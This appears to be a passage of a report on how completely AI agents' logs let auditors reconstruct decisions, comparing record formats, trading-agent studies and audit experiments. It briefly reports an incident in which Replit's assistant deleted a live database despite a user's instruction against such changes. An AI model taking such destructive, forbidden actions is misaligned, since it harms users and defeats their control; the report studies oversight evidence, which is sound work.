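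> In March the bank carried out 1,000 payments for our agent. In September, staff from outside the agent team drew 300 of them at random from the bank's list. They recovered and verified all twelve fields for 282 payments (94.0%, with a 95% interval of 90.7% to 96.2%), each within five working days. Of the 18 failures, 6 payments were missing from the agent's record and 12 lacked at least one field. We excluded no cases and have not changed the list of required fields since January.

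## How much context current systems preserve

A company cannot compare its own reconstruction success rate with those of other companies, because the closest measurements come from hand-made examples, research papers and test runs. These measurements do show which parts of an agent's context tend to be missing, and how much an investigator depends on the way a company organises its records.

### Seven properties in six record formats

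*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* is a pilot study from May 2026 by Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher. Solozobov checked sample records in six formats against the Decision Event Schema, a checklist of Solozobov's own design that divides an agent's decision into seven properties:

- **Inputs:** the information that went into the decision.
- **Policy basis:** the rule that the decision applied.
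- **Operator identity:** who was operating the agent.
- **Authorization envelope:** the limits of what the agent had permission to do.
- **Reasoning trace:** the model's deliberation before it acted.
- **Output action:** what the agent did, such as a tool call or a database change.
- **Post-condition state:** how things stood afterwards.

Solozobov's software gives each property one of four grades. A property is *fully fillable* if the record contains complete evidence of it, *partially fillable* if the evidence is scattered or incomplete, and *structurally unfillable* if the record contains nothing of the right kind. It is *opaque* if the evidence exists in principle but nobody outside the system can inspect it. A full grade scores 1, a partial grade 0.5 and the other two 0. The record's completeness is the average score over the seven properties.

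Three of the formats belong to agent software from Amazon (Bedrock Agents), Anthropic (Claude tool use) and OpenAI (the Agents SDK). LangSmith is a service for monitoring agents. The OpenTelemetry format also covers Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports its records in that format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

| Property | Amazon | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
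|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis | Full | Full | None | Full | None | None |
| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Authorization envelope | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Reasoning trace | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Output action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
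| Post-condition state | Full | None | Full | Full | None | Partial |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

All six formats keep records of some kind, and the action was recoverable in every example. But the rule behind the decision was recoverable in only half of the examples, and the model's reasoning in none. Solozobov uses the term *container fallacy* for the assumption that a system with a log must have enough evidence.

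Systems with the same score can be missing different information. OpenTelemetry and MCP both score 42.9%, but only the MCP example shows what the agent had permission to do.

The paying company's list does not require reasoning. On the other six properties, the Amazon and OpenAI examples are complete, and each of the other four examples has at least one gap. Even the two complete examples might not satisfy the company's list of twelve fields. None of the seven properties deals specifically with the model's version or the agent's memory, so a record could score well while omitting the note that probably caused the $48,000 error.

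### How the software grades one property

The program, the Decision Trace Reconstructor, sorts the entries in a record by time, groups them into decisions, and looks for the kind of entry that each property requires. In the Amazon example, one step checks the agent's action against a policy recorded as "refund-policy-v3". The program links that policy to the decision and grades the policy basis as full. If the example had left out the policy, the program would have graded the policy basis as structurally unfillable, as it did for Anthropic, OpenTelemetry and MCP.

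The full grade means the record names the policy. An auditor would also need the text of version 3 to judge the decision, and the grade does not show whether anyone kept that text.

### Why the scores do not rank the vendors

Solozobov had one example for each format. These were hand-made samples with placeholder times and contents, included with the program to show that it can read the format. A real record could score higher if a company had added its own entries about policies and permissions, or lower if it had removed confidential text.

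A property may be missing because the vendor's software does not record it, the company running the agent left a setting off, the program did not recognise the entry, or the sample omitted it, so the gap is not necessarily the vendor's fault. For instance, OpenTelemetry's conventions do not require entries on policy or authority, but a company can add them. MCP scores low partly because it records individual messages, and its example does not group them into steps that show the rule or the operator.

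Solozobov was also the only person to apply the grades. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same result, but this shows only that the program is consistent. A second person might disagree about what counts as complete evidence of a policy.

To see how high a record could score, Solozobov tested an example from another of their own systems, which is designed to link evidence from before and during an agent's run. It scored 85.7%, the same as Amazon and OpenAI. This was the practical maximum, six properties out of seven, because reasoning scored zero in every record.

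The plan after the pilot is a larger study in which two people grade 20 to 50 real records for each format. That would show how much records in the same format differ, which one example cannot. The larger study does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### The public record of the Replit incident

Solozobov also graded the public record of the incident in which Replit's assistant deleted a live database, and gave it 42.9%. Solozobov assembled the record from the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its four entries are the user's request, the model's unseen deliberation, the command to delete the database, and the deletion. The evidence was complete for the action and the operator's identity and partial for the inputs and the resulting state, but the record contained no evidence of the rule or the permission behind the deletion.

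None of the four entries records a policy, so the policy basis scored zero. Someone else might have given it a higher grade if they had treated the user's instruction against such changes as a policy and added it to the record. The 42.9% score reflects what an outsider could establish under one set of choices, and it cannot be compared with the scores for vendors' formats.

### Two related studies by Solozobov

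*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* applies the same program to 140 invented scenarios and reports average completeness between 53.6% and 100%. These figures look better than the pilot's partly because the scoring is more generous. The study gives full marks for reasoning that nobody can read, on the grounds that a record of what the agent could see and was allowed to do can take its place. The pilot gives none, and under its rule the study's range would be 39.3% to 85.7%.

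In these scenarios, agents whose actions needed a person's approval left the most complete records. Their records were 94.3% complete on average when everything ran within one governed system, and 79.3% when the task crossed into other software. This pattern is plausible because an approval step produces a record of authority. But the 20 scenarios behind the 94.3% scored almost identically, so they probably vary much less than real tasks do.

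*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, from July 2026, uses existing records of agents' runs instead of invented ones. Solozobov scored four inputs that looked similar and found that they held the equivalent of 5.5 to 10 of 12 required fields. None of the records met all six of the paper's conditions for replaying a decision.

An investigator therefore could not have used these records to carry out a faithful frozen replay. The sample is too small to show how common this problem is. It includes only one real testing harness, Inspect, along with records in general-purpose file formats. The paper argues for judging a record by its weakest required property, but the program it describes reports an average over the twelve fields.

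### What studies of trading agents record

In their November 2026 survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues noted which of ten signals, such as time-stamped inputs or human approvals, each study recorded. A signal counted only if it was part of the study's evidence about how the agent behaved. For example, comparing behaviour across models' training cutoffs counted as recording the model version, but just naming the model in a description of the setup did not.

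Four studies had three of the five elements in the survey's test for reconstructing a single decision, and no study had more. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money, and NextFund, a platform that tracks agents' portfolios, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the link from each order to its purpose. FinAbstain, a forecasting system that can decline to answer, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and referrals to a person. Authority-Inference Separation, a design that checks each trade an agent proposes before releasing it, recorded the link from order to purpose, the approvals and the policy version.

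If reasoning does not count, Authority-Inference Separation comes closest to preserving the full context, because it lacks only the time-stamped inputs. An auditor could use its records to establish that someone had authorised a trade, but not what the agent had read before proposing it. For the $48,000 payment, a similar record would settle the dispute about approval but would not show where the wrong account number came from.

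Ren and colleagues report that only a handful of studies linked orders to their purpose, recorded human intervention, used external records or reran decisions on identical inputs. Many recorded none of the ten signals. They do not report how many studies they classified or how many recorded each signal, so readers cannot calculate percentages.

The result also depends on the choice of elements. The five that Ren and colleagues counted include reasoning, but do not list retrieved context, tool calls or output separately. The survey's introduction describes the same test as recovering a decision's inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. Using that list might improve some studies' results and worsen others'.

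The survey is stronger evidence about research than about trading firms. Most of the studies tested whether an agent made money or had a bias, and the researchers had no duty to keep records for an auditor. A firm that trades for clients has such duties, and may keep approvals and order records that a research paper would not mention. It might still lack a record of the agent's memory, which existing rules do not clearly require it to keep.

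### Finding evidence in organised and unorganised records

Even if every record has survived, an investigator may not find the ones she needs to recover the context. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much the organisation of records matters. They used QuantHarness, their system for turning a written request into a trading strategy and testing it on past market data.

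The test used 44 records of QuantHarness runs, covering 30 tasks. A language model acted as the auditor and had to find particular pieces of evidence. It succeeded only if it returned the exact location and a matching hash. It searched three versions of each record, with the same limit on lookups for each version.

| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |
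| All the saved files, without their organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| The same files, sorted by stage and linked | 100% | 44 of 44 |

Adding the intermediate files to the final outputs raised the share of evidence found by about 16 percentage points. Organising those files raised it by another 57 points. For the paying company, organising would mean having a set of records that share the payment's identifier instead of a folder of logs from March.

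The replay in this test repeated the automatic checks and the test on past data, then used a saved recommendation to work out whether the system had authorised the strategy and which strategy it had accepted. This is close to repeating the gateway's rule check on the $48,000 payment. The replay did not run the agent again, so the perfect result does not show that the model would write the same strategy a second time.

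The records came from an experiment in which Mao and colleagues replaced the strategy in 14 of the 30 tasks after the reviewing step had approved it but before the system made it final. The system caught all 14 replacements when it compared the final strategy with the approved one, and accepted all 14 when it did not. The paying company's gateway had a similar fault, since it accepted an approval for a different account.

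The unorganised files scored low even though they held the same evidence as the organised version. An auditor with more lookups, or a simple program that searched for hashes, might have found much more of it. Mao and colleagues designed both the system and the organised version of its records, and they did not test human auditors. Still, investigators have limited time, so a company could probably raise its success rate by organising the evidence it already keeps.

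The 100% also applies only to evidence that QuantHarness had saved. The test doesn't show how often the system fails to save something an outsider later asks about.

### Security flaws as indirect evidence

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects for signs of poor record-keeping. The scanner, which detects security flaws, reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

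Nian and colleagues argue that an insecure system cannot produce trustworthy records. For example, an attacker who can make a tool run commands may also be able to edit the log. This is a good reason to doubt a log after an attack. But a tool's security does not determine how much context it records, since a tool that accepts unchecked input can still log every call in full and a secure tool may log nothing.

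The scan did not count missing fields or try to reconstruct an action. The number of findings also depends on how much code each project has and which rules the scanner applies. Only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence category. At least two of the projects have little in common with a payment agent. Generative Agents simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench is a benchmark for machine-learning experiments.

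Nian and colleagues call the findings proxy evidence rather than a measurement of auditability. They acknowledge that they built the scanner themselves and examined no commercial systems. Companies may keep internal records that do not appear in public code.

### Real actions in production

None of these studies measures the reconstruction success rate for real protected actions in production, meaning actions by agents that organisations rely on for everyday work. Measuring it would require a company's confidential records and a full count of actions from the systems that carried them out. Solozobov left companies' records out of the 140-scenario study because they were proprietary and the study had no ethics clearance to use them. Nian and colleagues left a complete audit of a single deployed system for future work, noting that it would require a system with known violations, a full set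 of evidence and someone to evaluate the result.

Mao and colleagues worked from a fixed set of records, verified each item with a hash and limited how long the auditor could search, as a production study would also need to do. But their runs were experiments on past market data, and they knew in advance which runs existed. A company also has to find out whether any actions are missing from its records.

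Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face involve real actions, but they cannot be used to estimate a general rate. Investigators usually study them because something went badly wrong, and may never learn how many actions there were in total.

Ren and colleagues propose a test using public data from Alpha Arena, a live trading contest. Agents in the contest gave justifications for their trades, and a public blockchain recorded the trades. Reviewers could compare each trade with its justification and flag any that did not match. They could also count the trades with no justification, which would measure coverage for actions involving real money.

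The comparison would still not give a reconstruction success rate, because it would not recover the rest of the action context. Ren and colleagues caution that someone must first confirm what each contest publishes.
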